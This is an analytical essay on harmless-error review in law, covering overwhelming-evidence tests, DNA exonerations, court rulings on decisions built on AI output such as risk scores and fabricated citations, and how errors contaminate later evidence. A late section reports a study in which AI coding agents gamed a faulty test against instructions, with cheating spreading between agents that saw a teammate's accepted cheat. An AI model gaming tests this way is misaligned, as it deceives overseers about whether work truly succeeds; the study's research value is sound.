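Suppose, however, that nine in ten caseworkers at this office deny such claims, but the one handling this claim has excused a single missed appointment in 45 of her last 50 cases. The chance that Y(no error) = 1, meaning a denial without the false report, is about 0.9 for an average caseworker and about 0.1 for this one. The second figure is the right one for judging whether the error caused the denial. It probably did, but a reviewer who relied on the average would call the error harmless.

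The reviewer has to ask what the remaining evidence overwhelmingly proves. The attendance record proves that the claimant missed the appointment, but it doesn't show whether this caseworker would have held it against her. If the rules required denial after one missed appointment, the choice of caseworker would hardly matter, and the case would resemble *Neder*.

Coberly, Suber and colleagues argue that appeal judges have made this mistake in *Brief of Legal Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2021), filed for eight law professors. In *State v. Watt* (2007), the jury improperly heard statements by the defendant's husband, who was charged alongside her with making methamphetamine. Washington's highest court called the error harmless because the other evidence was overwhelming. According to the brief, that evidence showed that a drug operation existed, but the real issue was whether she knew of it and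 took part.

### What can be said for the test

Judges who uphold a conviction on overwhelming evidence spare witnesses and victims a second trial that would probably end the same way. In the example from Rehnquist's opinion in *Neder*, the defendant never suggested that he had anything to say about materiality, so a new jury would have spent its time on the disputed questions that the first jury had already answered under proper instructions. A retrial seems unlikely to have helped anyone except a defendant hoping for a different verdict by chance.

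Epps opposes the test but sets out a more general argument for it. If harmless-error review is only about remedies, the judges agree that there was a violation and must decide whether a new trial is the right response. Courts deciding whether to grant an injunction routinely consider whether the person asking is likely to win the case, so appeal judges should be able to consider whether a defendant is likely to win a retrial. Epps replies that the judges are really deciding whether the conviction violated the defendant's rights, which depends on what happened to the real jury. The Court has never settled which view is correct.

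The overwhelming-evidence test also has a practical defence. Jurors give no reasons, so judges who try to trace an error's influence are guessing about private thoughts. The strength of the evidence is at least visible in the record, and both sides can argue about it. Asking about the error's effect was particularly awkward in *Neder*, because the jurors had obeyed an instruction to ignore materiality. They could not have made a proper finding about it, so under that approach every error of that kind would have been harmful by definition.

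These arguments are persuasive when nobody disputed the point in question, but weaker when the defendant did, because a retrial would give a jury something real to decide. The visibility of the evidence is also a doubtful advantage if it leads judges to answer an easier question than the one they were asked.

### David Pon's missing explanation

In 2021 the Supreme Court had a chance to settle the matter. A jury had convicted David Pon, a Florida eye doctor, of billing Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, for laser treatment of a disease that his patients did not have. *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, by Fletcher, Polite and Kane, describes a strong case against him. One expert had reviewed more than 10,000 eye images from 500 patients whom Pon had diagnosed with wet macular degeneration, and found that only five to ten of the patients had any form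 of macular degeneration. Pon testified that he could spot the disease very early and treat it without leaving the usual scar. Thirteen former patients testified for him.

One of them, J.L., was blind in his left eye and said Pon had done no tests on it. Prosecutors showed that Pon had billed Medicare for at least 52 procedures on that eye. The trial judge called this evidence "very damning". Pon asked to explain that he had examined the blind eye periodically to protect the good one, but the judge let him explain only a single surgery. A prosecutor then got him to admit that he had explained only three entries out of two pages.

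A divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit assumed that this restriction violated Pon's right to present a defence, but upheld the convictions because it found the evidence of guilt overwhelming. Coberly and colleagues object that the judges weighed only the prosecution's evidence. Pon's defence depended on the jurors believing him. The error made him look as if he had no answer, and a review of the government's evidence alone would not reveal that harm.

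Beverly Martin, the dissenting judge, made much the same objection as Scalia in *Sullivan*. She argued that judges who call an error harmless because they are sure the defendant is guilty are in effect ordering a conviction, which no trial judge may do.

They also do it with less information than the jurors had. Pon testified for more than three days. Appeal judges can read every word he said, but they cannot tell from a transcript whether he seemed evasive or sincere.

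Reviewing judges know how the trial ended, and this can make the evidence look stronger than it was. A judge who reads that an eyewitness picked out the defendant also knows that twelve jurors believed her, and may count that in her favour. But if the jurors also heard an improper confession, that may be why they believed her. The judge would then be assessing her evidence by a verdict that the error had helped to produce. Likewise, a reviewer might reason that our claimant's missed appointment must have been serious because the caseworker denied the claim, forgetting that the caseworker had also read about the undeclared income.

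Coberly and colleagues add that the test favors prosecutors who present a lot of evidence. A false DNA match may take ten minutes to present and decide the case, yet a court could find it harmless because of weeks of circumstantial testimony. Prosecutors who know this have a reason to present more evidence and less reason to avoid errors. Harvard's online teaching copy of the *Harrington* opinion ends with a related question: at a new trial, could the judge deliberately let the jury hear the two confessions again because the error is harmless?

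Pon's case doesn't illustrate well how much the choice of test matters, though. According to Fletcher and colleagues, the prosecutors did not mention the billings for the blind eye in their closing argument, and the judge told the jurors to consider only the crimes charged, which did not involve J.L. Pon also had no explanation for six of the tests. These facts bear on whether the error influenced the jury, and they are a better reason to uphold the verdict than the size of the government's case. Epps thinks it "quite likely" that judges who asked about influence would have found the error harmful, but the case seems closer to me.

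The professors counted eight federal appeals courts that consider the error's effect on the verdict in light of both sides' cases, and four, including the Eleventh Circuit, that uphold a conviction if the prosecution's evidence is overwhelming. Their lawyers wanted to persuade the justices that the courts were in conflict, so the count may overstate the split. The government framed the question more narrowly, as whether one court had misapplied an agreed framework. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pon v. United States* (2021), the Court declined to hear the case on 15 November 2021, leaving the disagreement unresolved.

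Coberly and colleagues also cite a 2005 article by Jason Solomon on habeas cases. Courts that focused on the error's effect upheld 47 per cent of convictions, while those that focused on the evidence of guilt upheld 93 per cent. The choice of test may not explain all of the gap, because judges are more likely to write about the strength of the evidence when it is strong, and in those cases either test would usually favour the prosecution.

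### What DNA testing revealed

DNA tests have since provided an independent check on some of these judgments. Brandon Garrett's *Judging Innocence* (2008) examined the cases of the first 200 people in the United States cleared by DNA tests after conviction. Courts had issued written decisions in 133 of the cases. In 43 of those, a court at some stage ruled an error harmless. In 21, a court agreed that the prisoner had a valid complaint but refused relief because it considered the error harmless.

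In 13 cases, a court described the evidence against an innocent person as "overwhelming". Garrett gives the number as 12 at one point, but a footnote names 13 people, and for one of them he quotes the words "extremely strong" instead.

For comparison, he randomly chose 121 other rape and murder cases without DNA tests, matched by state, charges and period.

| Ruling by at least one court | Exonerated people with written decisions (133) | Comparison cases (121) |
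|---|---|---|
| Error harmless | 32% | 26% |
| Valid complaint, but error harmless | 16% | 11% |
| Invalid complaint, and error harmless anyway | 14% | 9% |
| Evidence of guilt "overwhelming" | 10% | 8% |

Wetmore mistakenly reports the right-hand column as the figures for all 200 exonerated people. The two columns are fairly similar, and the exonerated group's figures may be higher only because its members pursued more rounds of review and so received more rulings. The exonerated prisoners did no better than the matched group of people convicted of similar crimes. Leaving out death-penalty cases, courts reversed 9 per cent of the exonerated group's convictions and 10 per cent of the comparison group's.

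One reason is that the evidence remaining after judges set the error aside was often wrong too. Eyewitnesses had testified against 79 per cent of the 200, and all of those witnesses were mistaken.

Ron Williamson's case shows how this can happen. An Oklahoma jury convicted him in 1988 of murdering Debra Carter, and he was sentenced to death. In 1991 the state's highest criminal court acknowledged errors at his trial but, according to Wetmore, thought they were outweighed by the other evidence, which included an account of a dream that prosecutors had presented as a confession. A federal court threw out the conviction in 1995 because his lawyer had defended him inadequately, and the judges who upheld that decision called the evidence "hardly overwhelming". DNA tests in 1999 cleared him and implicated Glenn Gore, a prosecution witness. Before anyone tested the DNA, two sets of judges had reached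 opposite views of the strength of largely the same evidence.

Idaho judges found that police had breached Christopher Tapp's right to counsel, but they held the error harmless, relying partly on admissions he made in later interviews. Those admissions were also false. In 2019 investigators used genetic genealogy to find the real killer, who confessed.

An exoneration proves that a court was wrong about guilt without proving that the errors at trial were harmful. Wetmore concludes from the DNA evidence in James Tillman's case that errors the court had called harmless contributed to his conviction. That doesn't follow. If the victim's mistaken identification would have persuaded the jurors anyway, the court was right that a better instruction would have changed nothing, even though Tillman was innocent. Garrett found twelve people whom new juries convicted again after an appeal court had ordered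 a retrial. A judge who had predicted a second conviction would have been right, even though the defendant was innocent.

We also can't tell from these cases how often the test fails, because nobody has a matching count of cases in which judges called an error harmless and the defendant was guilty. Garrett did find written decisions for 36 prisoners whose guilt DNA tests had confirmed, and courts had called the evidence "overwhelming" in three of those cases. He warns against comparing the two groups because this one is small and unusual.

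An invented example shows what the missing count would add. Suppose that 1,000 people appeal and 20 of them are innocent. Suppose also that courts call the evidence overwhelming for 10 per cent of the innocent and 8 per cent of the guilty, roughly the rates in Garrett's two groups. The courts would then call it overwhelming for 2 innocent people and about 78 guilty ones, so they would be right about guilt in 78 of 80 cases. But the innocent would make up 2.5 per cent of those 80, slightly more than their 2 per cent share of everyone who appealed. A finding of overwhelming evidence would therefore give no more reason to believe someone guilty than the conviction alone.

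## How courts have reviewed decisions that relied on faulty AI output

Judges have begun to review decisions in which the questionable material came from software rather than people, though such cases are still rare. *Beyond the Mirage* (2026), a New York State Bar Association article, cites a database of more than 1,000 American cases involving AI fabrications such as invented precedents. Most concern what lawyers filed rather than what judges decided. In *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a 2026 New York foreclosure appeal, the borrower's lawyer filed 23 fake citations and told the judges that they were not important to the main issues. The judges replied, "They are important to us," and the lawyer had to pay $5,000. The judges did not need to ask whether the fakes had affected a decision, because the other side had spotted them in time.

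Review is harder once the AI material is in the decision itself. Some reviewers have accepted the decision-maker's own account of what the AI contributed, others have checked whether the law supports the result anyway, and others have set the decision aside without asking whether the AI material made a difference.

### Taking the judge's word

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's criminal file and an interview. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone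 goes to prison.

At sentencing, the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history, his record on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" suggested he was extremely likely to reoffend.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He did not show that the scores were wrong, but complained that he could not check them because the developer, Northpointe, kept the calculation secret. He also objected that the scores describe groups rather than individuals and take gender into account. The judge refused the request, saying that he had used COMPAS to corroborate his findings and that if nobody had mentioned it "the sentence would have been exactly the same".

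In July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score as long as the score is not the determinative factor, and it found that the score had not been determinative in this case. The court relied on the sentencing transcript, which showed that the judge had weighed the usual factors, and on his later statement. It concluded that he had essentially given the score "little or no weight". Because the court found no violation of Loomis's rights, this was not formally a harmless-error ruling, but the court had to answer much the same question.

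The judge's statement is a claim about Y(no error), the sentence he would have passed without the scores, and he made it at a hearing about whether to undo his own sentence. The sentencing transcript is better evidence because it dates from the decision, and in it he listed the tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. Even his later account gives the sentence little support under an effect-based test as strict as *Chapman*, since scores that corroborated his findings presumably contributed to the sentence. But Wisconsin did not apply *Chapman*. It requires a defendant who claims that a judge relied on an improper factor to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, so any doubt counted against Loomis.

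His lawyer also made a damaging concession by telling the justices that he would not be challenging the same sentence if it had made no reference to COMPAS. That amounts to accepting that the sentence would have been lawful, but it leaves open whether the judge would have imposed it.

One justice wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" a score but may not "rely" on it. It is hard to see how a judge could follow this rule reliably, or how a reviewer could tell whether the judge had. The law professor Christopher Slobogin, quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, doubted that judges could follow the court's limits, since all else being equal a high score makes a light sentence much less likely. The justices also required sentencing judges to explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. This should give reviewers fuller records,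 but it also means that every sentence will come with independent reasons, even when the score changed the sentence.

The order of events seemed clearer in a case before Colombia's Constitutional Court. A mother had sued to make a health insurer waive the fees for her autistic son's care and cover his transport to therapy. On 30 January 2023 an appeal judge upheld a ruling in her favour. He also put questions to ChatGPT and copied the answers into his judgment. According to an Ámbito Jurídico explainer (2024), he said he did this to extend the arguments for the decision he had adopted.

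In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the Corte Constitucional de Colombia asked whether a judge or an AI had decided a case about fees for a boy's care, and whether the reasons came from the software's inventions and biases. In the judgment under review, the judge first stated the position he would take, then set out the constitutional rules and a precedent with matching facts, and found that the fees were a barrier to the boy's care. He announced his questions to ChatGPT only after that. The court concluded that he had used it after reaching and justifying the decision, so it had not replaced him and there was no breach of due process, but it criticised him for falling short on transparency and responsibility.

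This resembles the case of the caseworker who drafted her denial at 10.05 and opened the false report at 10.09. But her times came from the office software, whereas the judge could have consulted ChatGPT first and described it last in his judgment. The court had his word and a text consistent with it, but no independent record of when the conversation took place. The answer mattered less than in Loomis's case, though, because the court also examined the family's claim itself. It agreed with the earlier judges and extended the free transport beyond therapy sessions to the boy's other medical appointments.

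In another Colombian case, the evidence about timing pointed the other way. A man was on trial in Cali for sexual offences against a child. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that, before closing arguments, his lawyers found a draft conviction in the court's digital file, with an assessment of the evidence, an 18-year sentence and signs of AI use. The Supreme Court of Justice ruled in his favour, protecting his right to due process and an impartial trial. The draft's date was strong evidence, but mainly that the judge had made up his mind too early, and a draft written without AI would have been just as damaging.

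### Four precedents that did not exist

In August 2025 a junior civil judge in Vijayawada, India, ruled on a dispute over a property inspection. The defendants had objected to a court-appointed commissioner's report on the physical features of the land. The judge dismissed their objections and cited four precedents that did not exist.

The Andhra Pradesh High Court asked her to explain. According to TaxGuru, she replied that she had used an AI tool for the first time, had believed the citations were genuine and relevant, and had later failed to find them in official databases. Her reply was unusually good evidence that she had wrongly believed four earlier rulings supported her.

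The High Court decided the case on other grounds. In January 2026 Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari held that if the trial judge had correctly applied the right legal principles, the "mere mentioning of incorrect or non-existent rulings/citations" was no reason to undo her order. He would intervene only if the principle she applied was not actually the law, or if relying on fake rulings had led her to misapply it. LiveLaw's *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Citations Doesn't Vitiate Order If Correct Law Applied* reports that he found her order well reasoned and supported by law, and dismissed the challenge.

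Tilhari's test is a version of the correct-result approach. It is more defensible here than in a jury trial because appeal judges are experts on the law and need not imagine how jurors would have weighed evidence. If the law allowed only one answer to the defendants' objections, any competent judge would have reached it with or without the fake citations. The test works less well where the law leaves a choice, because a judge who learns that no precedent supports her might look harder at the other side's argument. Tilhari did not have to consider whether this judge would have. His job was also easier because the defendants mainly attacked the citations and said less about the merits of the commissioner's report.

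The case went to the Supreme Court of India, where two judges issued an interim order on 27 February 2026, *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026). They wrote that they were concerned with the process and not the decision on the merits. They declared that a decision based on fake judgments is "not an error in the decision making" but misconduct, and they barred the trial court from proceeding on the commissioner's report while the case was pending.

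The Supreme Court went further on 2 July 2026 in a different case. Jammu and Kashmir Bank had started insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, and the National Company Law Tribunal had relied on fake AI-generated precedents. According to IANS (2026), in *SC Zero Tolerance for AI-Generated Fake Judgments*, the judges called a ruling based on such precedents "no decision in the eyes of law". They set aside the orders of both that tribunal and the appeal tribunal above it, and told the first tribunal to decide again within two weeks. Mittal (2026), in *Citing AI-Generated Fake Precedents Is Advocate Misconduct*, reports that the rule makes such judgments void.

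Under the Supreme Court's rule, a correct result no longer saves a decision based on fake precedents. A reviewer still has to judge whether a particular decision was *based on* them, though this question may come up less often than before. A ruling may cite nine real cases and one invented one, or give a complete argument from the statute and add a fake case at the end. Tilhari's distinction between relying on a fake case and merely mentioning it would be a natural way to decide such rulings, but it requires judging how the fake case influenced the decision.

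### Decisions set aside or withdrawn

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia had even less evidence. Sufyan Esaam had divorced Nimat Shahid after notifying her by publication, a substitute for delivering the papers. She had moved to Texas, and she asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused in an order that relied on two non-existent cases.

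Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appeared to have drafted the order, and she had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. American judges sometimes sign orders that the winning side has drafted. Her brief on appeal contained 15 citations, of which 11 were either invented or irrelevant to the point. One of the fakes supported a request for legal fees. The appeal judges fined her $2,500, the maximum they could impose. They suspected AI but could only speculate, and they made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the fake cases into the order.

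The appeal judges had no transcript of the trial court's hearing. In that situation, Georgia's appeal judges normally presume that the trial judge followed the law. That presumption would have led them to uphold the order, but the two fake cases rebutted it. Without the presumption, the judges said, they could not meaningfully review the ruling, so they vacated it and ordered a new hearing. They did not ask whether the trial judge would have ruled the same way without the fake cases, or decide whether Esaam had searched for his wife properly.

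A reviewer can check whether a result was right only if the facts are in the record. Tilhari could compare the law on commissioners' reports with a reasoned order. The Georgia judges could look up the law on notice by publication, but they did not know what evidence the trial judge had heard about the husband's search.

Two federal judges withdrew their own rulings in 2025 because the opinions contained made-up citations, so no reviewing court had to decide whether the errors had changed the outcome. Julien Neals of New Jersey explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on a case called CorMedix, against his rules and the law school's. Henry Wingate of Mississippi said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool, to help draft the opinion, and that the court had published an early draft by mistake before anyone had checked the citations. The letters quoted in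 The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* explain how the citations got in but not whether they affected the outcome. The office that administers the federal courts told a senator that it does not systematically track such incidents, so nobody knows how many other rulings judges have withdrawn.

### A leftover line in Chubut

The oddest of these cases comes from the Argentine province of Chubut. On 4 June 2025 a judge in Esquel sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for breaking into a flat and stealing 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars. The prosecution relied heavily on a police officer's analysis of footage from nearby security cameras and on an expert's comparison of the images with the defendant and his car. The defence said he had been working in another town.

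Point IV of the written judgment dealt with the defence's objections to both pieces of evidence. Just above it, the judge had evidently forgotten to delete a sentence that reads, in English, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A*, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled a conviction on 15 October 2025 and ordered a new trial before another judge. Nobody had complained about AI, but while checking the trial judge's reasons, the appeal judges found a line left over from an AI assistant and acted on their own initiative. Judge Carina Estefanía explained that they did not know which assistant he had used or what he had asked it to do, so they could not trace his reasoning. The leftover line suggested that he had probably delegated the decision. She added that without it they would never have discovered the AI use.

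The line is weaker evidence of delegation than she thought. "Re-edited" implies that an earlier version of point IV existed. The judge may have written it himself and asked a chatbot to tidy it up, or the chatbot may have written both versions. There was also some evidence that he reached his decision before using the chatbot. He had announced the guilty verdict at the end of the trial, mentioning both objections, and promised written reasons later. Judge Martín Zacchino noted that the trial judge had dealt with the objections only briefly in that announcement. Colombia's Constitutional Court would probably have given it more weight.

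Zacchino also spotted that point IV wrongly described the camera footage as having been played at the trial. This error matters more than the leftover line because it concerns the main evidence against the defendant, although nobody can say whether the judge or the software made it.

Prosecutors challenged the annulment, and on 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed it in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The court held that a judgment is void only if a defect caused concrete harm to a party or substantially affected a constitutional guarantee. The province's rules on AI were binding on judges, but breaking them did not automatically void a judgment. The court also held that a judge's deliberation is secret, so he need not account for the materials he used, and reviewers should examine the reasons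 he gave. It sent the case back to the appeal court, with different judges, to decide the defence's original complaints about the evidence and the sentence.

Neither court knew what the trial judge had asked the chatbot. Estefanía and her colleagues counted this against the conviction, while the highest court counted it against the defendant. Neither court established whether the AI had influenced the decision, and the highest court treated the question as largely off limits. Its position does not fit neatly into any of the three responses, because it did not take the trial judge's word, endorse his result or void it.

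This position partly resembles the American rule that jurors may not testify about their deliberations. Its advantage is that reviewers can correct a bad reason whoever wrote it. The new appeal judges can find out whether the footage was played without knowing anything about the chatbot. But the position is hard on a defendant who complains that no judge weighed the evidence, because he has to prove concrete harm and most of the proof would lie in a deliberation he may not examine.

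Giammalva Bonfigli's *Copiar y pegar* compares the Esquel annulment with Colombia's T-323 and notes that both courts invoked the right to a judge appointed by law. The courts differed on what the evidence showed and what to do when it was insufficient. Argentine judges have since applied the requirement of harm to a lawyer's work as well. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an appeal court in Morón found fragments of a chatbot conversation in a lawyer's appeal. The court held that AI use is not by itself a ground for nullity and that the consequences depend on the quality of the arguments and on whether anyone suffered harm.

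### What the reviewers knew

The table covers the five decisions for which reviewers discussed the evidence most fully.

| Decision under review | Evidence about the AI's influence | What was missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis's sentence | Reasons given at sentencing; the judge's later statement | The same judge's sentences for similar offenders without scores | Upheld |
| Colombian health ruling | Order of the reasoning; the judge's stated purpose | A record of when he used ChatGPT | Upheld in part and extended |
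| Vijayawada property order | The judge's report that she had believed the citations | How she would have ruled had she known they were fake | Upheld by the High Court; Supreme Court then froze use of the commissioner's report |
| Georgia divorce order | Two fake cases, which the winning lawyer had also cited | A transcript; who wrote the passage | Vacated |
| Chubut conviction | The leftover line; an earlier oral verdict | The judge's request to the chatbot; the earlier version of point IV | Annulled, then annulment reversed |

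The outcomes do not depend on how strong the evidence was that the AI affected the decision. Loomis's judge told him that the risk tools were one reason for ruling out probation, and the sentence was upheld. In Georgia, the trial judge may have signed Lynch's draft order without paying much attention to the two fake cases it cited, yet the appeals court vacated it. The type of fault seems to explain the outcomes better. Anyone with a legal database can quickly confirm that a precedent does not exist, and a court that misses a fake one looks foolish. Nobody could show that Loomis's scores were wrong, because Northpointe would not disclose how it calculated them. This secrecy protected the sentence by hiding any error, which also left reviewers with no specific error whose effect they could assess.

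Some of the missing evidence would have been easy to keep. A saved, time-stamped conversation with the chatbot would have shown the Esquel judges whether their colleague had asked it to correct his prose or to answer the defence's objections, and whether he had asked before or after he announced the verdict.

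## When the error has shaped the rest of the evidence

Time-stamped records would also help a reviewer judge whether the other evidence is sound. When she sets aside a faulty item and weighs the rest of the file, she assumes that the rest would have looked the same without the fault. The overwhelming-evidence test depends entirely on that assumption, and the other tests depend on it whenever judges consider how strong the remaining evidence is. But the assumption can fail, because the people who produce evidence talk to each other and read the same files. Suppose a witness becomes sure that she has identified the right man because she has heard that he confessed. A judge can exclude the confession, but the testimony it influenced stays in the record. This is contamination, in which an error influences other evidence that then looks independent of it.

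### Confessions that change other evidence

Hasel and Kassin (2009), in *On the Presumption of Evidentiary Independence*, used a staged theft to test whether hearing about a confession can change an eyewitness's identification. Participants watched the theft and then viewed a line-up that did not include the thief, so anyone they picked was innocent. Two days later the researchers told them that certain members of the line-up had confessed or denied guilt under questioning. Of those who had picked someone and then heard that a different person had confessed, 61 per cent changed their identification. Of those who had picked nobody, half then chose the confessor.

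These witnesses had learned nothing new about the thief's face. In a real trial they could have testified against the person who confessed, and an appeal court that threw out the confession might well have counted their testimony as untainted. Real witnesses may be less likely to change their answers, since a defence lawyer can confront them with their first answer and the second may send somebody to prison.

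Trained examiners can change their minds too. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match in a real criminal investigation in 2000. Two other examiners who knew nothing of the background confirmed all five matches. A colleague then told the experts that the prints were the ones the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid bombing case. The experts did not know that this was the experiment. They could take as long as they liked and were instructed to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One expert called the pair a match again, three said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

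The study had only five participants and no group that re-examined old prints without the Madrid story, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency, though the agreement of the two outside examiners makes that less likely. The story pushed the experts away from a match, whereas news of a confession would push them towards one.

*Confessions That Corrupt* (Kassin, Bogart and Kerner, 2012) tested whether confessions contaminate other evidence in real cases, using the files of the Innocence Project, a legal organisation that seeks DNA tests for prisoners. Among people cleared by DNA, cases with a false confession were significantly more likely to contain several kinds of faulty evidence than cases with a mistaken eyewitness. Bad forensic science accompanied false confessions most often, followed by mistaken eyewitnesses and then informants. In cases with several errors, the confession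 had usually come first.

The order makes it less likely that police mostly obtained the confessions by confronting suspects with evidence that was already wrong. Careless or dishonest investigators could still have produced both the false confessions and the bad evidence that followed.

Courts face this problem because the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991) that a wrongly admitted confession can be harmless. Until then, appeal courts had reversed automatically. Hirsch (2007) argues in *Confessions and Harmless Error* for a return to automatic reversal, because judges who know about a confession cannot weigh the other evidence dispassionately. Even a judge who could do so would be misled if the confession had shaped that evidence. In Christopher Tapp's case, a judge who could forget the unlawful interviews would still have to ask whether they had produced the later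 admissions that the Idaho court relied on.

### One face match, two identifications

A wrong answer from an AI system can spread in the same way. Police use face-recognition software to search a collection of photographs for faces similar to one in a surveillance image. If they put one of the results in a line-up and a witness picks it, the file then contains two identifications, but the witness saw that photograph only because the software returned it.

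This happened to Trevis Williams in 2025. On 10 February, a woman cleaning a Manhattan apartment building saw a man exposing himself. According to a 2025 New York Times article, she recognised him as an Amazon delivery worker. The man was about 5 feet 6 inches tall and appeared to weigh about 160 pounds. Williams was 6 feet 2 inches and weighed 230 pounds, and his phone's location data showed him about 12 miles away. The police had his photograph because they had arrested him a week earlier over a fight.

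The detective sent the surveillance video to the police department's facial identification unit, which found no match. A few hours later she filed a possible match. *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter from the Legal Aid Society, which represented Williams, traces that match to a different unit in the intelligence division and says the society's lawyers do not know how that unit finds matches when the first cannot. The examiner warned in the report that Williams was only a "possible match" and that this was not enough to justify an arrest.

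Investigators then showed the woman six photographs, all of Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair. She picked Williams, and a detective wrote, "Confident it is him." On 21 April, police caught Williams entering the subway through an exit gate, learned that detectives wanted to question him, and took him into custody. He told them he had been working in Connecticut at the time of the crime and urged them to check his employment records. They charged him the next day. He spent more than two days in jail, and the case was dismissed in July.

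A police spokesman said that the department never relies on face recognition alone to make an arrest, and that the victim's identification provided the evidence to charge Williams. He also mentioned Williams's work history at Amazon. This is in effect a harmless-error argument, since a confident eyewitness remains without the face match. But the victim saw Williams's photograph only because the software had selected him for his resemblance to the man in the video. The strongest evidence against the match was his height, which a photograph of a face does not show.

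The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) explains why such line-ups mislead even a careful witness. It comes from the case of Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police arrested in 2024 after a face match. Police surround the candidate's photograph with "fillers", pictures of people they know to be innocent, chosen because they look like the candidate. The software picked the candidate because he looks like the culprit, so he will usually look more like the culprit than the fillers do. A witness with a good memory may therefore choose him even if he is innocent. The complaint concludes that her choice does not corroborate the match and "merely repeats it".

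That goes slightly too far, because the witness could have rejected him. Suppose that before the line-up a reviewer puts the chance that the candidate is guilty at 20 per cent. Suppose also that the witness would pick the real culprit 60 per cent of the time, an ordinary innocent suspect 5 per cent of the time, and an innocent lookalike 30 per cent of the time. If the reviewer treats the candidate as an ordinary suspect, the witness's choice raises the chance of guilt to 75 per cent. If she takes into account that software chose him for his resemblance, it rises only to 33 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show how much a line-up's apparent strength can depend on assuming it is independent of the face search.

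The assumption matters most when the next decision-maker sees only a summary. Dillon's complaint alleges that the officer told the judge who signed the arrest warrant about a "93% match" and said that a restaurant manager had picked out the same man. He allegedly left out that the manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, while Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. The judge would have seen two identifications and no reason to doubt either. According to the complaint, there are 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after face searches, and police used a photo line-up in more than half of them.

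In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a man to sue a detective over such an arrest. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge's ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". But a contaminated line-up could appear to supply the missing corroboration. Detroit and Indiana have a better safeguard, which requires police to have other evidence connecting a suspect to the crime, such as fingerprints or phone data, before they put a face match in a line-up.

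### Agents that saw a teammate cheat

Contamination can also happen without human involvement. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, increasingly work in teams and read each other's output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, registering each experiment's design and predictions beforehand.

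Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass it and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Others could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

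If ten agents gave the same wrong answer, a reviewer might count ten independent confirmations, even though nine of the agents had seen the first one's answer. Comparing the agents' code would not necessarily reveal this, because in the first experiment every agent that cheated wrote its own code.

Correcting the record only partly helped. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A benefits office that only adds "income report withdrawn" to a claimant's file should not assume that later readers will disregard the report.

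Most runs used a single OpenAI model, and results differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. The cheat also gave the agents a way to pass a test they could not pass honestly, and a false income report offers a caseworker nothing comparable. So we should not expect 94 per cent of caseworkers to repeat a colleague's mistake.

### Removing what the error influenced

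To correct for this, the reviewer puts the whole record in chronological order and finds where the error first appears. She then marks every later item whose author had seen the error or relied on something based on it. She sets those items aside along with the error and keeps the rest.

To see how this changes the result, suppose the welfare claimant's file is fuller than before:

| Date | Item | Had its author seen the false report? | Keep it? |
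|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Attendance record showing one missed appointment | No, it did not exist yet | Yes |
| 10 March | AI tool's false report of undeclared income | This is the error | No |
| 12 March | Interviewer's note that the claimant seemed "evasive about money" | Yes | No |
| 13 March | A second AI system's summary, rating the claim "high risk" | Yes, the report was in its input | No |
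| 14 March | Housing office's confirmation of her rent | No | Yes |
| 17 March | Colleague's second opinion, recommending denial | Yes | No |

The caseworker denies the claim on 19 March. If the reviewer removes only the AI report, four items, apparently from separate sources, still count against the claimant, and the reviewer will probably call the error harmless. If she also removes the items whose authors had seen the report, only the missed appointment counts against the claimant. If this is the caseworker who usually excuses a single missed appointment, the chance that she would have denied the claim anyway is about 10 per cent, so the error very probably caused the denial.

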